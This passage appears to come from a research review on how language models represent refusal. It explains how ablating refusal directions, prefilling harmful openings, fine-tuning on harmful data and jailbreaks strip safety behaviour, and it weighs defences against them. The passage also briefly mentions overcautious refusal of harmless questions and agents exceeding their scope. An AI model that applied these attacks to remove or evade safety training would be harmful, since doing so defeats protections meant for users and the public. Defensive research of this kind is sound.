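The most effective refusal directions come from middle layers, so the gradient must pass backward through the later layers to reach them. If a layer transforms every prompt's gradient in the same way, it can raise or lower the stable rank by a factor of at most κ², where κ is the ratio of the layer's largest stretch to its smallest across all directions. This limit is very loose, since κ = 2 allows a factor of 4 per layer and more than 65,000 over eight layers. In the nine settings tested, the stable rank of the gradients rose by a factor of 1.9 to 2.5 from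 the last layer to a middle one.

The formula for the stable rank of the refusal openings doesn't include model size, so the same refusals have the same stable rank whether they are used to train a model with 1 billion parameters or 70 billion. A larger model could still receive more varied training updates if its initial predictions differed more from one harmful prompt to the next, but nobody has measured this.

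### Whether the pushes explain the refusal direction

Labunets then compared the pushes with the refusal activations. For each prompt in seven sets, Labunets took one small training step on the first reply token and measured how the activation moved. Steps toward a refusal moved the activations along the refusal direction on average, and steps toward a harmful answer or a random English word moved them the opposite way. The movements and the refusal activations had similar stable ranks, of about 1 to 3, although 60 prompts would have allowed a rank of up to 60.

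The main axis of the movements only partly matched the refusal direction. At the middle layer, their average cosine similarity was 0.56, which is far more than chance would produce in a residual stream with 2,048 coordinates but leaves much of the direction unexplained. The smaller axes depended more on which prompts were used than on whether the target was a refusal.

A bigger problem is that this model had already learned to refuse. Any small step that makes a refusal more likely would probably move the activations along the direction the model already uses, regardless of what created that direction. The comparison is consistent with Labunets's explanation, but it can't show that training on the first token produced the refusal direction.

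### Refusal directions across post-training stages

The OLMo 2 developers released a checkpoint from each stage of training, which Labunets used to look for the stage at which a refusal direction starts to affect refusals. On 60 harmful prompts, the pretrained model rarely refused, and ablating its difference-in-means direction had almost no effect. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused nearly every prompt, and ablation reduced its refusals. Preference optimisation and reinforcement learning barely changed the direction, its length or the stable rank.

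Yet ablation removed clearly fewer refusals after supervised fine-tuning than after the later stages. If the stable rank hardly changed, it can't explain this difference. Later training may have made the model rely more on an existing direction, which would make ablation more effective without changing the number of dimensions.

The result for the pretrained model is also less informative than it looks, because ablation can't stop refusals that the model doesn't produce. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) cites earlier work in which other pretrained models refused enough harmful instructions for researchers to extract a refusal direction. Steering with that direction generally worked poorly in the models' post-trained versions. The earlier work had found that a direction from the post-trained model did work in the pretrained one. Perhaps a pretrained model can already turn this direction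 into a refusal, and post-training teaches it to activate the direction when a request is harmful.

A change in a refusal direction can be mistaken for a change in the number of directions. *RefusalGuard* (2026), which studies how later fine-tuning affects refusal, distinguishes two comparisons. Researchers can measure the new model's activations relative to the original model's refusal cone, or they can estimate a new cone and compare it with the old one. If training rotated a model's only refusal direction from (1, 0) to (0, 1), the first comparison would show refusal disappearing from the old direction, while the second would show that the model still had one refusal direction.

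The three training methods that Nguyen and colleagues compared mostly produced this kind of change. In Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B, each method produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from those of the other two methods. The directions from plain supervised fine-tuning and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the direction from training with written-out reasoning.

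Reasoning also changed where the difference between harmful and harmless prompts appears. In the Llama and Qwen models, the length of the refusal direction relative to the activations peaked in the middle-to-late layers under the other two methods, but rose gradually through the network with reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues describe refusal in this case as more distributed across layers. As with the small Llama models, that doesn't show an increase in dimensions.

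A change that first appears at one training stage may have been caused by an earlier one. *Similar Models Learn Differently* compared six branches with different late pretraining data. They refused at similar rates after supervised fine-tuning and diverged only under preference optimisation. The F statistic, which compares the differences between branches with the differences between repeated runs, rose from 3.3 to 16.4. Preference optimisation revealed a difference that pretraining had created. These results cover refusal rates, so they do not show whether the branches differed in geometry.

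Labunets's comparison could be repeated on a larger model with more checkpoints. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) describes 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, six of which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, without the supervised examples and preference pairs that contain refusals. If one of these six still had a working refusal direction, training on a repeated opening could not be the only way to create one.

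### Fine-tuning on more varied refusals

The best evidence that varied refusal openings affect ablation comes from an experiment in which Labunets changed the training data. In an earlier test, which only selected different prompts for a fixed model, prompts whose refusals had more varied openings gave activations with a higher stable rank, and ablation had slightly less effect on them. But those prompts may also have covered more varied topics, which raises the stable rank by itself.

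In the fine-tuning experiment, Labunets paired the same 40 harmless chemistry questions with five sets of refusals, which had 1, 4, 8, 12 and 16 different openings, used as equally as possible. By the formula above, the stable ranks of these targets were 1, 4, 8, 10 and about 13.3. Labunets trained a separate copy of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on each set and measured it as soon as it refused at least 60% of the questions, so that the copies would have similar refusal rates when measured.

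More openings raised the stable rank of the activations, especially in the middle and later layers, and ablating a single direction removed fewer refusals. During training, ablation lowered the refusal rate by at most 55 percentage points with eight openings and 37.5 points with 16.

The rise in stable rank could partly reflect differences in how the refusals are worded. Researchers record these activations just before the model writes its first token, so they must contain some information about which token comes next. Sixteen different refusal openings would therefore spread the activations out even if a single direction determined whether the model refused. Wording can't be the whole explanation, because it would not protect the refusals from ablation.

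It is still unclear whether refusal occupied more dimensions, because Labunets didn't test ablating several directions together. If ablating a second and third direction had removed the remaining refusals, that would have been good evidence of a larger refusal subspace. The difference-in-means may instead have been a worse estimate of a single refusal direction when the activations were more spread out.

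The gap between the copies might also depend on when they are compared, because with both eight and 16 openings, ablation was most effective during a short part of training and then became less effective. The refusals were for chemistry questions, and the model had already been through ordinary safety training, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if developers used varied refusals from the start.

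All of this comes from one small model and sets of 40 to 80 English prompts. In each test, the direction was ablated on the same prompts used to find it, which favours the attack. The derivation covers only supervised fine-tuning and the first token, while real refusals continue for many tokens and most models also undergo preference optimisation or reinforcement learning. Labunets thinks varied refusals are unlikely to be a complete defence.

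### Longer refusals

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) reported a larger effect in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (abliteration means removing a refusal direction from a model's weights). They suspected that refusals are easy to remove because they are short and formulaic. They fine-tuned three models on 4,289 harmful prompts with extended refusals, mixed with 5,711 ordinary requests. An extended refusal gives a neutral overview of the topic, declines to help, and then gives an ethical reason.

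They tested the models on 550 harmful questions and removed the most effective direction that still left the replies reasonably coherent:

| Model | Refusals after ablation, original model | Refusals after ablation, extended refusals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2 7B | 20.7% | 92.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 15.1% | 90.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 13.6% | 96.7% |

Abu Shairah and colleagues conclude that longer refusals spread the safety signal over several dimensions. They didn't count the dimensions, but they give two pieces of indirect evidence. Ablation did more damage to the retrained models, lowering Llama-2's MMLU score from 46.4 to 41.8 and making about 11% of its replies incoherent. It also left harmful and harmless prompts further apart in the retrained models than in the originals. In the smallest Qwen model, ablation reduced the distance between their average activations by 38% before the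 extra training and by 13% after it.

These signs would also appear if ablation had removed the wrong direction, and there is reason to suspect that it did. Researchers look for refusal directions just before the reply begins, but a model trained on extended refusals starts its reply with a neutral overview and may not trigger the refusal until several sentences later. Winninger's Qwen3 results may have the same problem.

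Labunets's explanation could also apply here, even if length plays no role. Extended refusals begin with an overview of the topic, so their first words vary far more than those of refusals that begin with "I cannot". An overview of email spoofing, for example, begins with "Email". Training on long refusals that all begin with "I" would show whether length matters.

The comparison has two other weaknesses. The retrained models received thousands of additional safety examples, so part of the improvement may come from the extra training rather than the form of the refusals. A control group trained on short refusals to the same prompts would have settled this. The judge also classified replies only as safe or unsafe, so a harmless overview that contained no refusal could count as one.

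### Adversarial training

Adversarial training perturbs a model's internal activations during training, so the model must learn to refuse despite the perturbations. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) expected this to spread refusal across more dimensions. They compared three versions of Llama-2 7B: the standard chat model, one trained with perturbations to the input token embeddings, and one trained with perturbations to the residual stream (latent adversarial training).

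For each version, they took the differences in activations between 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones and decomposed them into singular directions. They then ablated the version's own refusal direction and tested it on 520 harmful requests. The stable ranks in the table follow from the share of the first direction:

| Training | First direction's share | Second direction's share | Stable rank | Refusals after ablation |
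| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 49.4% | 4.8% | 2.0 | 20.4% |
| Disturbed inputs | 43.8% | 4.8% | 2.3 | 38.1% |
| Disturbed residual stream | About 54% | About 20% | About 1.9 | 16.9% |

Abbas and colleagues conclude that latent adversarial training concentrates refusal, because two directions account for about 74% of the total in the model trained this way, compared with 54% in the standard model and 49% in the third version. But most of the increase comes from the second direction, whose share is four times as large as in the standard model, so the training could equally be said to make refusal two-dimensional. The three versions hardly differ in stable rank, which depends only on the first direction's share.

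The order of the three versions fits Labunets's account, because the versions with a higher stable rank refused more after ablation. Three versions of one model are weak evidence for a relationship, though, and the confidence intervals for the 20.4% and 16.9% overlap. The direction from the latent-trained version was also more effective on all three versions than those from the other two. The 38.1% for the model with disturbed inputs was therefore partly due to a poor choice of direction, and it overstates how well that model's refusals resist ablation.

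Other methods ablate the refusal direction during training, so that the model learns to refuse without it. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024) presents one such method, which reduced the success of ablation on Llama-3 8B from 53% to 10%, according to Young's review of these defences in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026). *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) ablates the direction at random during training, which Young credits with cutting attack success by about 95%. In that paper's tests on Llama-3 8B, ablating a single fixed direction gave a better balance of robustness and general ability than ablating a separate direction for each layer or a direction recalculated during training.

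Neither result shows that these models learn a backup direction, since a model might instead rotate its refusal direction or restore the missing signal in later layers. Young also mentions a 7-billion-parameter model in which adversarial safety training moved refusal to an earlier layer, where it still had few dimensions. A model can therefore become more resistant to a particular attack without using a larger refusal subspace.

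### Refusal training with few weight changes

Some training methods limit the number of dimensions in advance. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves a model's weight matrix W as it is and trains a small addition to it:

new output = Wx + B(Ax)

If A has k rows and B has k columns, the addition can change the output along at most k directions, whatever the input x is. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used this method to train models on refusals alone. In Qwen2.5 7B, the success rate of one set of jailbreaks fell from 40.1% to 7.8%, while the score on a mathematics test fell only from 71.2 to 70.2. Training all the weights on the same data nearly eliminated successful jailbreaks but lowered the mathematics score to 60.4.

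Mou and colleagues report that the safety changes occupy a low-rank subspace largely perpendicular to the directions the original weights use most. This shows that a model can learn to refuse well from changes confined to a few directions in each matrix. It doesn't show that ordinary safety training is also low-dimensional, because the low rank is a property of the method. Later layers can also turn the weight changes into a more complicated pattern of activations, which studying the weights would not reveal.

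### Newer and older models of similar size

Newer models might spread refusal over more dimensions than older models of the same size if developers now use more varied refusals, more reasoning and more adversarial training, but there is little direct evidence for this. Young compared older and newer releases from several model families and found that refusals were not always harder to remove from the newer ones. The result depended on the pair of models and the method.

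Young's review also cites a study of 24 open models in which vulnerability to ablation didn't follow model size. The safety training method and the architecture were the best predictors. This fits the large gap between the Qwen generations. However, vulnerability is an indirect measure of dimension, and a newer model can resist ablation for other reasons.

One of these reasons is that harmless prompts may not lie near zero along the refusal direction. Ablation sets every prompt's component along that direction to zero, so it works only if the model doesn't refuse at zero. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* found that harmless prompts are close to zero in Gemma 2B but not in Llama-3 8B. Suppose that harmful prompts average 10 along the direction, harmless ones average −4, and the model refuses anything above −1. Ablation would move every prompt to 0, and the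 model would still refuse, even though refusal has only one dimension. Harmless prompts in Llama-3 8B evidently aren't far enough from zero to cause this, since Arditi and colleagues suppressed almost all of its refusals, but they could be farther away in a newer model.

Behavioural tests also show uneven changes between model generations. In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) evaluated more than 120 models on safety, security and privacy and found diminishing returns from scale. GPT-5 scored 3.8 points higher overall than its predecessor but 21.7 points lower on privacy. In one comparison of models with the same base architecture, a particular method of training on another model's outputs reduced a robustness score from 56.9 to 2.6. That score measures how well models handle reworded language tasks, so it doesn't directly measure refusal, but the drop shows how much training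 can change a model's behaviour without changing its size.

Experiments on the OLMo 2 family could separate the effects of size and training more cleanly than comparisons of finished chat models. Researchers could fine-tune its 1-, 7-, 13- and 32-billion-parameter models on the same prompts, once with a single refusal opening and once with 16, and then ablate increasing numbers of directions in each. If the number of directions needed to suppress refusal rose with the variety of openings but stayed the same across sizes, Labunets's explanation would be enough. If it rose with size even when every refusal had the same opening, the extra dimensions in larger models would need another explanation.

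## What more dimensions would show about the depth of alignment

If larger models do use more dimensions for refusal, that would be reasonable evidence that some edits to their activations work less well, but poor evidence of how they behave under other attacks or in situations their training didn't cover. Concluding that their safety training goes deeper would require several more inferences, most of them weak.

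### Three senses of depth

Safety training can be deep in at least three ways. It can affect a long stretch of the model's reply, build several internal mechanisms that support refusal, or produce safe behaviour that carries over to new situations.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, studied depth within the reply. They paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers and compared a chat model with its pretrained version at each token of the answer:

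difference at token k = KL(chat model's predictions, pretrained model's predictions), given the request and the first k − 1 tokens of the answer

In the Llama-2 and Gemma models they tested, the difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. This matters because the probability of a harmful answer is a product:

P(whole answer) = P(first token) × P(the rest, given the first token)

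If training lowers the probability that the model starts a harmful answer to 0 but leaves the probability that it continues one at 1, the product is 0 and the model looks perfectly safe. But the model will still give the whole answer if anything gets it past the first token. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2 7B continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases. With 40 tokens, it did so in 57.0%.

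The opening words matter just as much for preventing harmful answers. The pretrained Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when its reply had to begin "I apologize, but I cannot". A model can therefore appear safe after learning little more than how to begin. Qi and colleagues suggest that ordinary training doesn't push it to learn more. People who write example replies don't write refusals that start halfway through a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, a model that already opens with a refusal rarely produces the harmful openings that would lower its reward.

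They then fine-tuned the chat model on replies that begin harmfully and turn into a refusal. The success rate of attacks with five supplied tokens fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. On the same requests, the success rate of adversarial suffixes fell from 36.5% to 18.4%.

Others have since extended the effect further into the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a staged form of preference optimisation suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly in total as the standard form. At tokens 20 to 100, average suppression was 9.0, compared with 3.3 for the standard form. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) suggests that the model's recognition of harm extends deeper into a reply than its refusals do. Researchers took the tokens that normally introduce an assistant's reply and inserted them partway through a harmful reply. The activations at those tokens clearly separated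 harmful from harmless text, and the separation became clearer the longer the reply had run. Activations at the ordinary tokens of the reply gave a much weaker signal. The model seems to have information about harm that it doesn't use once it has started to comply.

The number of refusal dimensions has more to do with how many mechanisms support refusal than with how far safety training reaches into a reply, and the number and the depth can change separately. Llama-2 7B began its refusals with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of the requests. Both phrases start with "I", so by the formula in the previous section the stable rank of these openings is at most 1/0.961, or about 1.04. Qi and colleagues took the refusals in their extra training data from the same model, so the openings were probably just as uniform. Their training reached further into the reply, but there is no obvious reason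 it would add refusal dimensions. They didn't count refusal directions, so this is a guess.

Whether safe behaviour generalises depends on more than refusal. A model might receive a harmful request in an unfamiliar language, or cause harm during a long task that nobody meant to be harmful. For example, an AI agent might exceed its permitted scope during an ordinary task without receiving any harmful request it could refuse.

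### More dimensions do not have to mean redundancy

The argument that more dimensions mean deeper alignment starts from redundancy. If refusal occupies several dimensions, one part can fail while another still produces the refusal. That should make refusal harder to remove, and safety that is harder to remove seems deeper.

Whether several dimensions provide redundancy depends on how the model combines them. Take two toy models in which harmful prompts have the activation (1, 1) and harmless ones (0, 0). The first refuses if either coordinate exceeds 0.5, and the second refuses only if both do. Any count of dimensions based only on activations gives the same result for both models, because their activations are identical. But if researchers set one coordinate to zero, the first model still refuses harmful prompts and the second answers them.

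With more dimensions, the gap widens. Suppose that an attack disables each of k signals with probability q, independently of the others. The chance that the model still refuses is

1 − qᵏ, if any one signal is enough

(1 − q)ᵏ, if the model needs all of them

With three signals and q = ½, the chances are 87.5% and 12.5%. Extra dimensions can therefore make refusal more fragile.

In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) argue that current models have several refusal features but no working redundancy among them. Ablating the difference-in-means direction alone sharply raised the attack success rate in four models. The paper calls such refusal "fail-open" because a partial failure leads to compliance.

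Their evidence doesn't quite establish this, because ablating one direction can remove several redundant signals at once. In the either-model, the difference-in-means is (1, 1), and ablating it moves every harmful prompt to (0, 0). This removes both signals, although either alone would have been enough for refusal. The independent directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found are better evidence for this conclusion, since ablating just one of them stops some refusals.

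### One cause behind several directions

Refusal directions that back each other up can still all fail together if they depend on the same earlier signal. For example, a model that fails to recognise a request as harmful won't activate any of them.

Suppose that an attack blocks the recognition of harm with probability c, and otherwise disables each refusal direction independently with probability q. If any one direction is enough for a refusal, the chance that the attack succeeds is

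c + (1 − c)qᵏ

With c = 0.2 and q = 0.5, the attack succeeds 60% of the time against one direction, 30% against three, and slightly more than 20% against ten. Adding more directions cannot bring the rate below c.

Representational independence doesn't rule out a shared cause. Two directions activated by the same harm signal can easily be independent in this sense, because ablating either one leaves the signal in place and the other direction active.

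There is some evidence that attacks reach this earlier stage, where the model recognises harm. Zhao and colleagues found that persuasive prompts sometimes weakened the harmfulness signal as well as the refusal signal. Coalson and Hong found that all six kinds of jailbreak they tested reduced the expression of the refusal direction, by up to 83%. The jailbreaks either hid the harm from the model or interfered with refusal at a later stage, and backup directions would help only in the second case. The results in *Any-Depth Alignment* suggest that the second case is common once a harmful reply is under way, since the model still recognises the harm at that point.

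### Harder to remove

Extra directions also don't necessarily make an attack much harder. Once researchers know the directions, they can remove the whole subspace with one projection, so removing five takes little more work than removing one. Finding them is harder, but Winninger estimates that his method takes seconds, compared with hours for the cone search. A higher count protects a model only if the extra directions are hard to find or if removing them damages the model.

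Refusal can also become harder to remove without gaining any dimensions. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, train a model so that harmful and harmless prompts overlap along the difference-in-means direction. At each layer they reduce

separability = (harmful mean − harmless mean)² / (harmful variance + harmless variance)

where all four quantities refer to how far the activations extend along that direction. If the means are 10 apart and each variance is 1, separability is 100/2 = 50. If the means are only 1 apart and each variance is 4, it is 1/8, and the direction says very little about whether a prompt is harmful. Other terms in the loss train the model to keep refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

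Brugere and colleagues' method had the best average score against five attacks, compared with six other defences on eight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. The score measures both the quality and the harmfulness of replies. They infer that refusal must now depend on structure that remains after the estimated direction is removed. That structure could be multidimensional, nonlinear, or a single direction that the difference-in-means no longer finds. A researcher who saw only the resistance to ablation might easily mistake any of these for a larger refusal subspace.

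### Other ways to remove refusal

Resistance to ablation may not protect a model against other attacks. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, researchers trained Llama-3 8B to refuse while they randomly ablated its refusal direction, and also trained it to recover from harmful openings in its replies. Without the training on harmful openings, the model was less resistant to adversarial suffixes, so training against ablation didn't provide all of its protection against them.

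Fine-tuning on harmful examples is a more serious problem. Qi and colleagues found that six training steps raised Llama-2 7B's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%, and that the model's predictions changed most at the first few tokens. The version they had trained to recover from harmful openings kept more of its safety when they fine-tuned it on harmless data, but it was still vulnerable to harmful data. They also designed a training objective that limits changes to the first tokens. With this objective, fine-tuning on harmful examples produced a rate of 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under ordinary fine-tuning. The objective could help a company that lets customers fine-tune a model on its servers, but it can't protect an open model, because anyone with the weights can choose a different objective.

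We have no strong reason to expect extra refusal dimensions to make refusal harder to remove by fine-tuning, because fine-tuning doesn't have to remove the directions themselves. If ten directions all feed one later stage that turns them into "I cannot", changing that stage would stop all ten from causing refusals. But fine-tuning might have to change more of the model if each direction had its own route to the output, so the question is still open.

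Few studies could settle what more dimensions show about the depth of alignment, because most test a narrow range of attacks. Brugere and colleagues surveyed earlier defences against ablation and found that each had been tested against at most one ablation attack. They treat harmful fine-tuning as a separate threat and leave it out of their main evaluation. Abbas and colleagues did compare the geometry of three versions of a model, but they acknowledge that they tested only one form of ablation and didn't comprehensively evaluate other attacks.

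*A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) indirectly supports a link between broader safety training and resistance to ablation. It compares models trained on different kinds of safety pretraining data. One model, whose data included rephrased text with added labels, refused about as many harmful requests after ablation as before. Refusal rates fell more in models trained without the labels or whose safety training concentrated on a narrow style of refusal. The study used only 50 harmful prompts per model, so small differences are unreliable, and it compares refusal rates rather than dimensions.

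### Robust refusal and good judgement

A model could have refusals that nobody can remove and still be bad at telling which requests are harmful. For example, it might use ten independent mechanisms to refuse every request that mentions knives. Its refusals would be highly redundant, but it would refuse cooks' questions about knives and answer dangerous requests that don't use the word.

Training can produce milder versions of this. For example, the models that Nguyen and colleagues trained were more likely to refuse innocent requests that sounded dangerous. The number of dimensions can also rise without any gain in judgement. Labunets raised the stable rank by training a model to refuse harmless chemistry questions and to begin its refusals in more varied ways, which could not have taught it more about harm.

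More refusal dimensions also wouldn't mean the model knows less about how to cause harm. Winninger suggests ablating the refusal subspace to check whether a safety-trained model still contains harmful knowledge. If it does, the extra dimensions only make that knowledge harder to reach.

Researchers would need to test a model's judgement separately from its dimension count. They could write pairs of similar requests, one harmful and one harmless, on topics and in languages absent from the safety training. A model whose safety training generalises should refuse the harmful request and answer the harmless one. The ablation experiments so far don't show whether models with higher dimension counts do better on such pairs.

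### Why redundancy is still worth having

Redundancy doesn't have to reflect better judgement to be useful, and developers can train for it deliberately. Coalson and Hong find a refusal direction, ablate it, and train the model until it refuses without that direction. They then find the new direction the model relies on, ablate both, and repeat. In each round they minimise

loss = −log P(refusal, with all earlier directions ablated) + λ × KL(original predictions, new predictions)

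The first term applies to harmful prompts, and the second keeps the model close to its original behaviour on harmless ones. The parameter λ sets the balance between the two terms.

Across six kinds of jailbreak, the average attack success rate fell to 1.6%. The reduction was between 90.3% and 97.3% compared with the undefended versions of the five models. The trained models still answered 88.5% of benign prompts on average, though this figure may be somewhat inflated because the training data included 200 prompts from XSTest, which is also one of the tests. Coalson and Hong report that the models had learned several refusal directions that the jailbreaks couldn't fully suppress at the same time.

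This is the best evidence that redundancy matters beyond ablation, because the researchers trained against ablation but tested with prompts. It doesn't show that extra dimensions protect a model when they arise by accident, as they might in a larger model. The training explicitly required each new direction to work without the others, which ordinary safety training doesn't do.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) applies a similar idea to attention heads. It found that safety depended on a small subset of heads, so its training method switches heads off at random to make the model spread its safety behaviour over more of them. The paper reports better robustness with no loss of general ability. Many heads can write along the same direction, so a model could gain this kind of redundancy while refusal stayed one-dimensional.

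Redundancy is also easy to measure directly. Researchers could report the largest number m such that a model still refuses after any m of its known refusal directions are removed. In the toy models above, with the two coordinates as the known directions, m is 1 for the either-model and 0 for the both-model, although both use two dimensions. This would measure robustness better than a dimension count does, but it would cover only the directions that researchers had found. Removing one well-chosen direction can still stop the either-model from refusing, even though its m is 1.

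### Whether the count can track capability

If every concept gains dimensions as models get wider, a rise in the number of refusal dimensions would not by itself show that alignment is keeping pace with capability.

Researchers would need to count the dimensions of some unrelated control concept in the same models. They could then compare the growth of the two:

relative growth = (refusal count in large model / refusal count in small model) ÷ (control count in large model / control count in small model)

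If refusal goes from 2 to 6 dimensions while the control goes from 4 to 12, both triple and the relative growth is 1. If the control stays at 4, the relative growth is 3, and the expansion of refusal needs its own explanation.

Little is known about whether other concepts follow the same pattern as refusal. Teo and colleagues found that wider models represented emotion more clearly, which hints that width affects more than refusal. However, they measured how well linear classifiers worked, not how many dimensions emotion occupied. Labunets says it is unclear whether other widely shared concepts have the same geometry as refusal.

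A good control has to resemble refusal in the ways that affect the number of dimensions counted. A model refuses only certain requests, and its refusals usually start with the same few words. A broad topic such as sport would be a poor control because it is not a behaviour triggered by certain requests and has no fixed opening. A better control would be a harmless habit that researchers train into the model, such as answering every gardening question with a short poem. The control set should have as many examples and as many different openings as the set of refusals.

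Even a relative growth well above 1 wouldn't show that alignment was keeping pace with dangerous capability, because refusal dimensions and dangerous capability have no common unit. If the number of refusal dimensions doubled while a model's score on a test of hazardous knowledge rose from 40% to 80%, we still couldn't tell whether the extra dimensions were enough. It would be more useful to compare the effort needed to remove refusal at each model size with what the resulting model can do.

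### A study that could separate the explanations

Researchers could extend the OLMo 2 experiment proposed in the previous section. Two of its four models, with 13 and 32 billion parameters, have the same width, so comparing them would show whether anything other than width matters.

The researchers would train each of the four models twice from its pretrained version, using the same safety examples in the same order, once with a single refusal opening and once with 16. In each run, the model would also learn the gardening habit with the same number of openings. The researchers should train all the weights, because low-rank adaptation would itself limit the number of dimensions. Larger models may learn to refuse sooner, so the researchers should make each comparison both after the same number of examples and at the same refusal rate.

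Researchers need to choose how they will count dimensions before they see the results. The main count could be the smallest number of directions whose complete ablation stops half of the refusals, with a second threshold at 80%. They would also measure the stable rank, the largest cone, and m. They would use the same prompts and judges for every model, but separate prompts for finding directions and for testing them. The judges should score coherence and evasiveness as well as harm, since Brugere and colleagues point out that gibberish counts as safe under a single harm score.

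Two baselines would help separate real structure from the effects of model width. One is a set of random directions from the part of the space that activations occupy, chosen by the same selection procedure as the refusal directions. The other is an arbitrary split of harmless prompts into two groups. When activations have more coordinates than there are prompts, some direction will usually separate any two groups perfectly, so a method that finds several dimensions for an arbitrary split is measuring noise.

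The main explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Refusal count | Control count | Other results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Width spreads every concept | Rises up to 13B, then stays the same at 32B | Rises by a similar factor | m need not rise |
| Varied openings raise the count | Higher with 16 openings, similar at every size | Higher with 16 openings | No better judgement on new topics |
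| Size spreads refusal in particular | Rises with size, including from 13B to 32B | Stays about the same | m need not rise |
| Size adds backup mechanisms | Rises with size | May or may not rise | m rises, and more refusals survive jailbreaks |
| Larger models only refuse more firmly | Ablation count rises while the largest cone shrinks | Stays about the same | One direction still induces refusal |

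More than one explanation could be right. Width might raise every count a little, for example, while varied openings raise them much more.

The researchers would test the link with depth by giving every model the same jailbreaks, harmful fine-tuning, and pairs of harmful and harmless requests on new topics. They could then check whether models with higher dimension counts do better than others of the same size. Four sizes, two sets of openings and three training runs of each would give 24 models. Brugere and colleagues also repeat each attack three times for every training run, which shows how much of a difference comes from the training and how much from the attack.

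The four models in this design have only three widths, too few to establish the shape of a trend, and the larger OLMo 2 models were pretrained on more text. Training a series of small models from scratch, with six or more widths but the same number of layers and the same text, would avoid both problems. Those models might be too small to refuse the way large ones do, so running both experiments would be most informative.
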